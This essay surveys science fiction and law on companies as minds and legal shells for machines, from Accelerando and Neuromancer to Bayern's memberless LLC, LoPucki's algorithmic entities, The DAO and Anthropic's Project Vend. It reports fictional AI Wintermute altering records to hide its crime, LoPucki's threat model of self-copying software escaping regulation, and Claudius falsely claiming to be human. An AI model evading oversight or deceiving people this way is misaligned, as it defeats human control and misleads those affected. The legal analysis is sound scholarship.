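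Humans help start this transformation. Amber's kingdom lives off the trade in raw matter around Jupiter, and the people who first plan to dismantle that planet still remember being human. Eight billion of the ten billion people alive join the transformation, and the other two billion end up in the ruins. The passage about them shows most clearly how far the human role has shrunk since Manfred wrote his first company. Towers of airborne machinery larger than cyclones clear away what is left of the cities of Europe and the North American coast, while the survivors huddle behind walls, "mistaking acceleration for collapse". They are under threat only because they live on material that somebody else wants.

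The Vile Offspring also reconstruct the dead from historical records, often badly. These people have no place in the economy that made them, and the human refugees who have settled in floating cities on Saturn have to house them. The humans then argue over whether to stay or flee. Stross's *Survivor* (2005), the final chapter, opens with some of those who fled. They live in a diamond cylinder fifty kilometres long, more than ten light-years from "the wreckage of Earth", and the solar system is now off-limits to them.

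### AI, capitalism or both

Stross has described *Accelerando* as a book that looks cheerfully optimistic about technology while "horrible things are happening" in the background. In his summary, "Capitalism eats everything", and competition then goes so far that nothing merely human can keep up. He compares people to the dodo, a fat and slow source of food. (The uploaded crew of Amber's starship eat simulated dodo, sautéed.)

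Every outbreak of runaway nanotechnology in *Accelerando* is dealt with, but nobody finds a way to contain the economy. Carpet-bombing ends one outbreak in Australia, and a planetary defence system that grew out of the World Health Organization contains a million more. Reviewers have disagreed about where the danger in the novel comes from. *Publishers Weekly* took the subject to be people's failure to cope with nanotechnology "run amok".

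Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, puts more weight on AI, and presents the conversion of all matter by AIs as the seemingly inevitable result of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence becomes too advanced for humans to predict. This reading fits the ending well, but it fits the beginning less well because the buyers and sellers of asteroids are still human. Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando II* finds a Swiftian satire of present-day economic trends, but values the book more as a model of how civilisations develop, which it connects to the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by how much energy they can use. Marszalski starts from economics, which has always been about meeting human needs when goods are scarce, and asks what happens to it when the participants are no longer human. Canavan counts *Accelerando* among the stories that portray capitalism itself as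 a nonhuman intelligence.

The readings that combine AI and capitalism fit the text best. Competition explains why companies and people keep remaking themselves, and machine intelligence explains why they can go as far as taking planets apart. The disaster also differs from that of the paperclip maximiser, where a designer gives a machine a bad goal. In *Accelerando*, each company or mind only has to outdo its rivals, and there is no such designer or single goal. A machine that did exactly what its owner wanted would still have been under pressure to join in.

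## Companies as minds and persons in other science fiction

The idea of a company that has escaped its makers' control also appears outside science fiction, in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). Landowners' agents who come to evict tenant farmers from worn-out cotton land blame the bank, which they call a monster that breathes profits, eats interest and will die if it stops growing. When the tenants object that a bank is only made of men, the agents answer that every man in the bank hates what it does, but it does it anyway: "Men made it, but they can't control it." Later a tenant threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to flatten his house. The driver replies that somebody else would take over the tractor, that his orders came from the bank, and that the bank supposedly gets its orders from the East. "Who can we shoot?" the tenant asks, and the driver thinks there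 may be nobody. The argument that nobody controls the bank suits the agents, who are doing the evicting, and Steinbeck writes that some of them find in the arithmetic "a refuge from thought and from feeling". The tenant doesn't accept the argument, and says that because men made this bad thing, men can change it.

### Villains, minds and legal shells

The answer to the tenant's question depends on what kind of company he is facing, and science-fiction writers have imagined at least three.

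In some science fiction, the villain is a company that people control. In the film *Alien* (1979), a company secretly orders a spaceship to bring home a deadly creature and classes the crew as expendable. Presumably some person or committee at head office gave the order, and better people might have given a different one.

A company can instead be a collective mind, with aims that belong to nobody in it. Replacing the directors would then change little, because their successors would pursue the same aims.

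A company with no mind of its own can also serve as a legal shell for a machine. It owns property and goes to court on behalf of a robot or program that the law does not recognise as a person. Striking the company off the register would end its rights to own property and to sue, but leave the machine running.

Only the collective mind bears directly on whether companies are already a kind of AI. The legal shell matters because it could give an actual AI the powers of a company. William Gibson put versions of all three into one novel.

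### Neuromancer: the organism and the family firm

In Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a mysterious employer hires Case, a hacker, for a break-in. The target is Tessier-Ashpool, a rich and reclusive family firm that owns most of a resort in orbit. The employer turns out to be Wintermute, one of the family's own AIs, which is paying Case to free it from its built-in limits.

The big multinationals, which Gibson calls zaibatsus after the Japanese conglomerates of the early twentieth century, stay mostly in the background. Case reflects that, "viewed as organisms, they had attained a kind of immortality". Assassinating a dozen key executives would not kill a company, because others would take their jobs and consult its records. Case doesn't mention the legal reasons why a company outlives its owners. He has always assumed that the top bosses would be "both more and less than people", having gradually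 and willingly adapted themselves to the organism they serve.

This is one of the clearest statements in fiction of the company as a collective mind, but Gibson does little to support it. Case is musing, and he puts part of the idea as a question, asking whether the zaibatsus weren't more like hives. The reader never sees a zaibatsu make a decision, so ordinary ambitious people may be making all the decisions.

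Pilsch (2015), a literary critic, takes the hives more seriously. Case dreams of a wasps' nest with the Tessier-Ashpool logo on its side, and earlier critics had connected the insects with the family's cloning and incest. Pilsch notices that Gibson also uses insect imagery for people who merely work for others. Case's partner Molly has "an insect calm", and the smile of their boss, Armitage, means as much as the twitch of an antenna. In Pilsch's reading, a multinational uses people as a medium for handling flows of money too large for any human mind, and Tessier-Ashpool tried to become a hive and failed.

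Armitage is Pilsch's best example. He was a colonel whose mind broke after his own commanders betrayed him, and Wintermute found him in a French asylum and built him a new personality. When he has nothing to do, he sits and stares at the wall. Pilsch sees him as the perfect corporate employee. But an AI rebuilt Armitage, so he is better evidence of how Wintermute treats people than of how companies treat them.

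It is hard to say who decides things at Tessier-Ashpool. Nobody has traded a share in it for over a century. Most of the family, including various clones, take turns in cold sleep, during which they are legally dead, and a law firm in London keeps track of who is awake and holds power of attorney. One of the founders, Marie-France Tessier, refused cold sleep and commissioned the AIs to make the company's decisions. Her daughter 3Jane recalls that the family was to become "a hive, each of us units of a larger entity". Marie-France's husband, Ashpool, could not accept this and strangled her. Afterwards the family lost all direction and withdrew into its villa.

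The company run by AIs was therefore only ever a plan, and it ended when one shareholder murdered another. Tessier-Ashpool is thus a poor example of the immortal organism Case has in mind. Case calls it an atavism, a clan among corporations, and is struck by how human its founder seemed in death, with one foot bare and the other in a velvet slipper.

The law in *Neuromancer* restrains AIs much more than it restrains companies. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but the family owns its software and the computer it runs on. The Flatline, the recorded mind of a dead hacker, jokes that it is as if somebody owned your brain and everything you know, "but your thoughts have Swiss citizenship". An agency called Turing will wipe any AI that starts working out how to make itself more intelligent.

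The Flatline also sees that this law may be difficult to enforce, because he can't think how anyone would tell a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own. Case has just run into the same problem. He needs a powerful virus for the break-in, and one arrives from a firm in Frankfurt. He traces the firm's ownership to another firm in Berne and, after three more steps, to Tessier-Ashpool. The family's subsidiary has supplied the weapon for an attack on the family, and Wintermute is probably responsible. An inspector checking the accounts would have found only a software company shipping software. The group of companies works as a legal shell here, although nobody set it up as one.

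Wintermute wants to merge with the family's other AI, Neuromancer, but doesn't know why. "I'm under compulsion myself," it tells Case, comparing itself to a salmon swimming upstream. Case eventually concludes that Marie-France built the compulsion into it. If so, her machine did what she designed it to do, but the result was not what she had planned. The merged intelligence tells Case that she "couldn't imagine what I'd be like". It shows no interest in running Tessier-Ashpool or the world, and prefers to talk to another of its kind it has found in the Centauri system. It has also altered Turing's records to remove the evidence of the crime.

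In *Neuromancer*, Wintermute thinks fast, but its plot takes years. When 3Jane was a child, it spoke to her like a ghost and gave her hints that later helped her tamper with her father's cold sleep. Case pictures a spider slowly spinning webs while Ashpool slept. The plot is slow because Wintermute depends on people. It needs them to steal and fight for it, and to say a password that 3Jane knows and it does not. People are mainly useful to it for such jobs. It pays Case and Molly well, and it blows Armitage out of a spacecraft when he breaks down.

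### The Borg and other hives

Gibson's hives belong to a tradition that the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Hive Minds* traces back to H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901). The entry notes that writers often use "hive mind" for any linking of minds in which "the whole becomes dominant over the parts". Most novels about hivelike human societies treat them as repugnant. Writers treat hives that can absorb ordinary people with particular dread. An example is the Borg in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), cyborgs who share one mind and forcibly add other species to it.

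In *Resistance is futile*, Coulter (2016) reads the Borg as a metaphor for the corporation. Coulter argues that the corporation is a new form of superorganism, a colony that behaves in many ways like a single animal, as an ants' nest does. Coulter also argues that the corporation is now the dominant species on the planet, and that a global "corporate hive-mind" is the main obstacle to dealing with climate change. People usually describe companies as persons or as machines. Coulter thinks neither description is accurate or helps anyone to resist corporate power, but that a biological one might.

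The comparison works best for growth. The Borg assimilate a species and keep whatever is useful about it, much as a large company buys a small one for its patents and engineers. The comparison works less well for internal organization. A Borg drone has no life outside the collective and can't choose to leave, but an employee can move to a competitor for better pay. The Borg also have no equivalent of disputes between shareholders and managers. The idea of a single corporate hive-mind is even harder to defend, because companies compete with one another and some make their money from wind turbines. The Borg may also be an unfortunate choice for encouraging people to resist, since their best-known saying, "Resistance is futile," is the one Coulter uses as a title.

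Fictional hives differ in where the thinking happens, which allows more precise comparisons with companies. In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985) and its sequel, the queens are intelligent and the workers are mindless extensions of their will. A firm in which the founder decides everything is a little like this, and the tenant in Steinbeck's novel would know whom to blame for its decisions. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) contains a dialogue about Aunt Hillary, an anthill that is intelligent although each of its ants is an automaton. A company with a mind of its own would also have to think as a whole, separately from its members. Bruce Sterling's story "Swarm" (1982) has a vast hive that normally has no intelligence but can respond when an intelligent species intrudes. This hive may be the most like a large company, which can run on routine for years until a lawsuit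 or a rival forces somebody to think.

### Saturn's Children: robots that need an owner

Stross's *Saturn's Children* (2008) takes place about two hundred years after the last human died. Robots with minds modelled on the human brain have settled the solar system. They have kept human law, under which a robot is property. Companies are still legal persons, so a robot can have legal standing only through a company that owns it. A child in Stross's earlier *Accelerando* escapes her mother in this way, but in *Saturn's Children* a whole society relies on the arrangement. A rich minority, the aristos, own most of the other robots and control many of them with slave chips.

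The narrator, Freya Nakamichi-47, was built as a companion for human beings but woke only after they had died out. When an aristo's attendant mistakes her for a shirking indentured worker, she replies that she is "a free woman". She has little money. A hotel room on Mercury costs as much a night as her old room on Venus did a month, and she consoles herself that "at least I own all my own assets".

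The aristos' power rests partly on a safety rule. Stross prints Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics at the front of the book, and the second requires a robot to obey human beings unless their orders conflict with the first, which forbids harming humans. The humans are gone, but the robots still aren't free, and DeLong (2009) explains why in *I Feel an Attack of Constitutional Law Coming on…*. Robots need not obey one another, but they apparently must obey "persons", and a company is a person. A robot that owns a company can therefore use it to give orders that other robots must follow.

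DeLong, an economist, compares this with the history of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. Republicans passed it after the Civil War to protect former slaves from their former masters. Among other things, it forbids states to take any person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts then held that corporations were persons too, so companies could use the amendment against government regulation. In both cases, people wrote a rule with human beings in mind, and companies benefited because the law treated them as persons. But Stross's robots lose their freedom because companies count as persons, whereas the same legal step did not in itself place the former slaves under anyone's orders.

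Asimov's law refers to "human beings", not "persons", so somebody must have decided that the two meant the same, but this part of the mechanism remains vague. DeLong says only that this "appears" to be how it works. The novelist Ken MacLeod, who reviewed *Saturn's Children* in Crooked Timber's *Thank God it's Friday* (2009), wanted more detail on how the ruling class "rules through corporate personhood and property rights", and remarked that few science-fiction books leave the reader wanting more explanation. Even so, the idea is a sound warning that an instruction to obey humans protects them only as long as nobody can change who counts as human.

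Individual aristos, with names, tastes and grudges, make all the companies' decisions, and they mostly want money, status and amusement. Freya has to leave Venus because she offended an aristo who was bored with gambling. In this respect the companies are like villainous companies run by humans, but with robots in charge.

The most chilling company in the opening chapters is a travel firm. Freya flies to Mercury inside Lindy, a talkative and embarrassingly affectionate travel pod, who thanks her for choosing "my owners, Astradyne Tours" and is thrilled to be on her first flight. As they brake at Mercury, Lindy stops answering. An unfamiliar male voice thanks Freya for travelling with Astradyne and tells her to wait for a green light above her "disposable pod". Mechanical arms then cut her out of Lindy's body. No executive appears, and nothing suggests that anyone at Astradyne wished Lindy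 harm. The firm presumably finds it cheaper to grow a new pod than to send the old one back, and the law treats a pod as packaging even if it can fall in love. The episode can be explained without a corporate mind, which is perhaps a point against assuming one in real cases of corporate indifference.

The machine society in *Saturn's Children* does business slowly because of the distances involved, and faster minds do nothing to shorten the delays. The ship between Venus and Mercury takes half a year, and the passage to Saturn takes six years. A message from the dwarf planet Eris takes eight hours and is expensive. On Mercury, Freya finds a message from her sister that is forty days old and cost about a week's wages to send. Such delays would be intolerable for a modern multinational.

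Humans have no purpose in this economy. "Human" remains a legal category, but no living creature fits it, and companies have taken humans' place in it.

### The Corporation Wars: buying yourself as scrap

MacLeod provided some of the missing detail in his own trilogy, *The Corporation Wars* (2016–2017). Companies run by AIs are developing a planetary system light years from Earth under the laws of the Direction, a distant human government. Some of their mining robots become conscious, rebel and call themselves freebots. To suppress the rebellion, the companies revive the minds of soldiers who died long ago.

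In *The Corporation Wars*, robots called freebots want to be legal persons but can't be, so they use corporations as the nearest substitute. Letson (2018), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Corporation Wars*, quotes a senior freebot's explanation, which starts from the premise that "corporations are legal persons". Each freebot has registered a company that owns the robot's body and everything the robot produces, including its thoughts. "Yes, that is sad," the freebot admits, but it is the best they can manage for now.

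The freebots first had to get away from their owners. A robot that has started to think for itself no longer does its job reliably, so in accounting terms the freebots were "malfunctioning and of low value", and shell companies could buy them as scrap or salvage. Letson finds the scheme both ingenious and funny. Much of the joke is that consciousness, the freebots' best claim to be persons, is treated in the accounts as a defect, which lowers their price enough for them to buy themselves.

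The scheme rests on the same principle as Aron Salomon's boot company, but Salomon was already a person when he registered his company, whereas a freebot is only its company's main asset. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could presumably seize the robot, along with its acts and thoughts. It is also unclear who owns the company. A robot that can't own itself could hardly own shares, so another company would have to hold them, and that company would need an owner too. The simplest solution would be a ring of companies that own one another, like those in Manfred Macx's network. Freya and her sisters would face the same problem.

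Of the three works, this one has the fastest companies. Letson describes the freebots' status as still in litigation, with legal subsidiaries arguing the case at computer speed. That speed has not brought a settlement. Each side can answer the other's arguments as quickly as it receives them, so working faster may only produce more litigation. The two sides also can't easily refer the matter to Earth, because getting an answer would take years.

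The AIs that manage the companies make the decisions, and they want control of the system's resources. The law lets them own thinking machines, sue one another and send soldiers into battle. Those soldiers are people, which reverses the usual arrangement: companies run by machines employ humans to fight other machines. A freebot registers a company to avoid being commanded by anyone else, whereas Stross's aristos own companies in order to command other robots. Both use the same legal device, which doesn't depend on whether the machine inside can think.

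## Companies without people in law and practice

The robots and fugitives in these novels can hide behind companies because nobody requires a human to run each company. Real company law has rules about this, but they are easier to avoid than they look.

### Who can be a director

The companies in Manfred Macx's network have only other companies as directors. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being. In the UK, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one human director. A network like Manfred's would therefore seem to break the law in both places.

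The British rule requiring at least one human director would not have stopped Manfred from registering his companies in London when Stross wrote about them, because it came later. Before the 2006 Act, the UK did not restrict the appointment of companies as directors, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2017). Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* came into force in October 2008, and some companies that had only corporate directors got two more years to appoint a human one.

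The requirement for a human director might not stop Manfred now either. When a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one but must allow it at least a month. A company that ignores the order commits an offence, and in England and Wales it can be fined up to £500 a day for continuing to ignore it. Officials would have to order each company separately, and they would struggle to keep up with how quickly Manfred's network adds new ones.

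Manfred also has an easy way to comply. Section 155 doesn't limit how many boards one person can sit on, so he could make his manager, Annette, a director of every company. She would then owe legal duties to all of them, and people could hold her responsible for what they did, even if software went on making the decisions. The rule's main practical effect is probably to provide somebody to blame, who may not be the one in charge.

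Under Delaware law, a board of directors manages a company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), a law professor, tested this exception by founding BA 230 Corporation. Its certificate says that it has no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, manages it. Delaware granted the charter, and LoPucki concluded that no human being has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation.

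The charter is weaker evidence than a court judgment, because an official can accept a filing without ruling that every clause in it is valid. Daeenabi still describes American corporate law as requiring human boards, and argues that legislators should let companies appoint AI directors as well. But LoPucki's reading fits the wording of the statute, so although Manfred's design would fail in Delaware with companies on the board, a version with no board might be valid.

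### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, avoids the problem of boards by using a limited liability company, or LLC. This American business form limits its owners' liability, as a corporation does, but lets them organise it more or less as they like. The owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions.

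Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that software, like people, can hold and send Bitcoin, a digital currency, without a bank. Bayern imagined a program that runs a network of vending machines. It could check that somebody had refilled a machine and then pay them. But the program could not own the machines or make a contract, because the law does not treat it as a person.

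Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out a solution in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the equipment that runs the software, and any rights in the software itself, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

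The software controls a legal person, the LLC, without becoming one itself. If the software initiates the purchase of a warehouse, the LLC is the buyer. MacLeod's robots do something similar when they register companies to own themselves, but Bayern's software doesn't need to be conscious or even very sophisticated. An online service that rents out computing power by fixed rules would be enough.

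### Would the courts allow it?

Most of the argument is about step 4. The main critic, Scherer (2018), argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on this view a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern reads the objection as mainly that judges would find the scheme too strange to tolerate, whatever the statutes literally permit.

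Bayern answers that a statute's definitions do not override its operative provisions. Under New York's rules on winding up a company, an LLC can survive for a time without members in some circumstances, so the definition can't mean that an LLC must always have them. Scherer had also argued that New York's lawmakers must have had human managers in mind, because they wrote "him or her". Bayern replies that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

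Bayern is convincing about the pronouns but less so about the definition, because a rule that lets a company survive a gap between owners does not obviously let it operate without owners permanently. LoPucki, who takes the prospect of such companies seriously, also finds Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable.

The dispute may not matter much, because Bayern has another version that never leaves a company without members. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each still has one member, so the rules about companies without members don't apply. LoPucki accepts that this would work. Scherer, in a passage Bayern quotes, saw nothing in the statutes that would obviously prevent it.

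A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. To be safe, the founder pays 20 of them a little more to vote against everything. At most 980 would then approve a change, which is too few to overrule the software. In a summary for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) asks whether such a company differs from one with no members.

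Officials who register companies would have little chance to object. Under the model statute that Bayern discusses, the founder files a certificate with basic details such as the company's name and address, and the operating agreement stays private. A court could intervene only if somebody discovered the arrangement and sued. Bayern adds that American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that registered it, so a founder needs only one state to allow the scheme. Unlike the rest of the argument, the point about secrecy shows only that such a company would be hard to detect, which is also true of many illegal companies.

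### LoPucki's warning

Bayern saw few drawbacks in letting software control companies, because a program can already do much the same with the help of one willing person. LoPucki, who calls a company controlled solely by software an algorithmic entity, thinks the arrangement is dangerous because it removes that person.

Even a fairly unscrupulous owner would stop at some point, he argues, but software will have no sympathy for anyone unless somebody has programmed it to. The government can threaten an owner with prison, and friends and relatives can make their disapproval felt, but none of this works on a program. Software is also easy to copy. Suppose that ten countries are considering a ban on algorithmic entities and that each is 90% likely to adopt one. An entity that copied itself into all ten could expect to survive in one of them. (More exactly, if the ten decisions were independent,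 it would have about a 65% chance of surviving somewhere.)

LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, where having no body to arrest helps most. A program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom can collect bitcoins without any legal status, but it can't rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could invent a human being to do these things, but that would itself be fraud, and somebody would eventually want to meet the person. A company would give the program a respectable, lawful identity, and could send a different representative each time without surprising anyone.

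Rules that require human directors would be only a partial defence. Software that controlled a company's voting shares could elect human directors, tell them what to do and replace any who refused. The law generally requires directors to use their own judgement in the company's interests, but LoPucki notes that dominant shareholders commonly get their way anyway.

LoPucki doubts that governments can solve the problem. Most American states did not ask who controlled the companies they registered, and they compete for the fees. To avoid a new law, a company can move its registration elsewhere without moving its business. But he mentions a German rule that may be more promising, under which shareholders can be liable for damage if they knowingly let somebody who isn't allowed to be a director run their company. Such a rule puts pressure on the people who set up the arrangement, who can still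 be deterred.

The claim about ruthlessness is the weakest part of the warning because it is a guess about how software will behave. The claims about deterrence and copying depend much less on what the software is like. They are also based on a real difference from ordinary companies, which need people, who can refuse orders or go to prison. An algorithmic entity would still hire people for physical work, but they might not know what their employer was.

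### The law in 2026

Lawmakers have since made some kinds of automated company easier to set up but have refused to treat AI as a person. The online article *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* reports that, by June 2025, Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah had created types of company that members can run through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

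Utah is also one of two states, with Idaho, that have barred their courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person. The laws also cover animals, nature and inanimate objects, and Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes them as a backlash against campaigns to extend legal rights. Utah's two positions are compatible because, when code runs a company, the legal person is the company, not the code. For the same reason, the bans would probably not affect Bayern's scheme, which does not require a court to recognise the software as a person.

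A stricter UK rule, section 156A of the *Companies Act 2006*, would require every director to be human, with exceptions allowed by ministers, and would make any other appointment void. In August 2026 this newer section was still in force only "for specified purposes", so in practice companies still needed only one human director.

California has instead restricted automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Its No Robo Bosses Act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, and requires a human to corroborate the result when they rely mainly on one (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Tobey, Carr and Atleson found no other state with such a ban. The governor had signed the act by 1 October (Hale 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). A company with no people in it could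 still hire Californians, but it would need to involve a human before it could lawfully dismiss them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes using companies to control AIs. Its "A-corp" would be a company run by AIs and owned by human beings, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court. The aim is to let people tell one AI from another among millions and trace an AI's actions back to the people behind it, whereas LoPucki feared that companies would give software an identity to hide behind. The proposal works only if the owners are known and can't leave the company as the founder does in Bayern's scheme.

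### The DAO

The most famous attempt to run an organisation by code took place in 2016, outside company law. The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund on Ethereum. Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of who owns its currency, ether, and runs programs that can hold ether and pay it out. People at Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the fund's code. In a sale that ended that May, investors sent the fund about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, in exchange for tokens that carried votes.

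Anyone who wanted money from The DAO could submit a proposal. Token holders voted on it, and the program would pay if enough of them agreed. The fund had no directors or employees, but people called curators checked where the money was going before a proposal could go to a vote. Software counted the votes and held the money, but people were supposed to choose the investments, so The DAO automated much less than Manfred's network does.

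Investors who disagreed with the others could leave and take their share of the ether into a new fund with the same code. But the program paid investors before recording that they had left, so an investor could request the same money again before the record was updated. On 17 June 2016, somebody used this flaw to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, which was nearly a third of the fund.

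The program could not distinguish this from an ordinary withdrawal, and nobody had the authority to stop it. But the rules for new funds kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers and users time to argue about what to do. In July most of them switched to a new version of the Ethereum software, which moved the ether to a program that let investors reclaim it.

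Some users objected that investors had agreed to be bound by the code, and that the attacker had only used it as written. They kept the old version running, with the theft still on record, and it survives as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

The people who ran the network reversed the loss without a court by agreeing to change the record of who owned what. Manfred's trick with the music rights could be undone the same way, since a right can move only as long as the people who keep the records cooperate. The rescue also depended on the size of the theft. Thousands of people would probably not have changed their software to help one investor who had lost a few hundred dollars.

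The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that The DAO's tokens were securities, like shares, so the laws on selling investments applied even though a program had issued the tokens.

### Project Vend

The DAO's program followed fixed rules. Since 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has tried giving the decisions to a model that can read, plan and talk to customers. The first business it tried this with was a small shop in its San Francisco office, much like Bayern's 2014 example.

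Anthropic ran the experiment, Project Vend, with the AI security firm Andon Labs. The shopkeeper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which said that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit selling products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service.

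The first trial lasted about a month, according to Al-Sibai. Anthropic wrote that if it were expanding into vending machines, it "would not hire Claudius". At one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before it placed an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

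Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, a chief executive called Seymour Cash. In one message, Cash reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55, and ended with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Some nights the two AIs chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite Cash's management.

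Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots. The groups in Shaw's 1932 experiment benefited because members caught each other's mistakes, but a manager who thinks exactly like the employee is much less useful for catching them. Clothius, an AI that designed T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful, perhaps because it had a separate job.

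Procedures helped most. When a customer asked for something new, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time before answering, so it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but more realistic ones. Anthropic says it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". This is some evidence that a company's abilities lie in its routines as well as in whoever carries them out.

Most of the remaining failures were misjudgements about people and the law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both AIs supported the idea until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, one of them convinced Claudius that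 an employee called Mihir had won the job itself, and the organisers had to step in.

None of this looks like the ruthlessness that LoPucki expected. Anthropic attributes many of the mistakes to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is only slightly reassuring, because somebody could train a model to drive a harder bargain, and newer models may well avoid the mistakes these older ones made.

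LoPucki thought a simple program on a cheap computer could run a vending business for years. He may still be right about a machine that sells crisps at fixed prices, because customers can't talk it into a discount. Claudius had a harder job because its customers could ask for anything and enjoyed trying to trick it.

### What still needs a person

Much of Manfred's design now exists in some form. Software can set prices, choose suppliers and negotiate with customers, and programs can give each other instructions, as Cash and Claudius did. Companies are also quick and cheap to register. LoPucki put the lowest cost at about seventy dollars and the shortest time at about an hour, although Delaware charged $1,000 for its one-hour service. Even at seventy dollars each, however, registering Manfred's 1,048,575 companies would cost about $73 million.

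Payments are only partly automated. Banks normally have to identify their customers, so a company without people would need a human agent to open an account. It could avoid this by using Bitcoin, as Bayern recognized, but only with suppliers who accept it. Anthropic did not let Claudius pay for anything by itself, and a person checked every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

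Large contracts need signatures that software can't provide. Before a big deal, the other side usually wants a letter from the company's lawyers confirming that the company has properly authorised it. LoPucki argues that two companies that manage each other could produce all the consents needed, but a lawyer would still have to be willing to sign the letter.

A lawsuit is a greater danger to a company with no people, because a defendant who doesn't reply can lose automatically. Bayern suggests paying a lawyer in advance and giving them the power only to defend the company. That would probably deal with an occasional claim, but not with a flood of lawsuits like the one Manfred's network faced.

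An LLC with no members could be sued in its own name and would pay any damages from its own assets. Claudius's instructions called it the owner of the business, but it had no company and legally owned nothing, so a customer with food poisoning would have had to sue Anthropic or Andon Labs.

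## Kuipers's case that corporations are intelligent agents

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that a company can be an artificial agent even if it contains no AI. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he considers the risk of a robot takeover very small, and thinks people have overlooked the artificial creatures they already live among. Gizmodo's *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures are already among us, argues scientist* likened the paper's abstract to the opening of a Charles Stross novel.

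### Sensors, records and procedures

Kuipers takes his definition of an agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook. The book defines an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors, such as a person's eyes or a robot's cameras, and acts on it through actuators, such as hands or motors. Kuipers doesn't list a company's sensors, but a supermarket chain, for example, takes in information through its tills and stock counts, and acts by ordering goods, changing prices and opening shops.

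A thermostat would also pass this test, so Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent must represent knowledge and draw inferences from it. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases, reports and memos, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its staff. That includes the corporate culture, the way people do things at that firm.

Corporations make some inferences by following fixed business processes. A bank might refuse every loan above a certain multiple of the applicant's income, without anyone thinking the matter through again. In other cases, one person makes a decision, and colleagues check it against the company's goals, priorities and values before the company acts.

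One objection is that the staff do all the thinking. Kuipers accepts this for very small companies, whose agency he says nobody could distinguish from their founders'. Aron Salomon's boot business would be one example. Kuipers's claim is about large, lasting organisations, including governments, churches and unions as well as businesses.

### Apple without Steve Jobs

Kuipers's main evidence that a large company is distinct from its leaders is that Apple got rid of its co-founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. If Apple and Jobs had been the same agent, Kuipers argues, this could not have happened. (Strictly, the board took away Jobs's operating role, and he resigned a few months later.)

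Kuipers agrees that the episode can also be described as a power struggle among senior managers, but argues that such struggles are how a company makes up its mind. He compares them to neurons that excite and inhibit one another until one signal wins. People usually say that a person made a choice, even though the person's neurons produced it.

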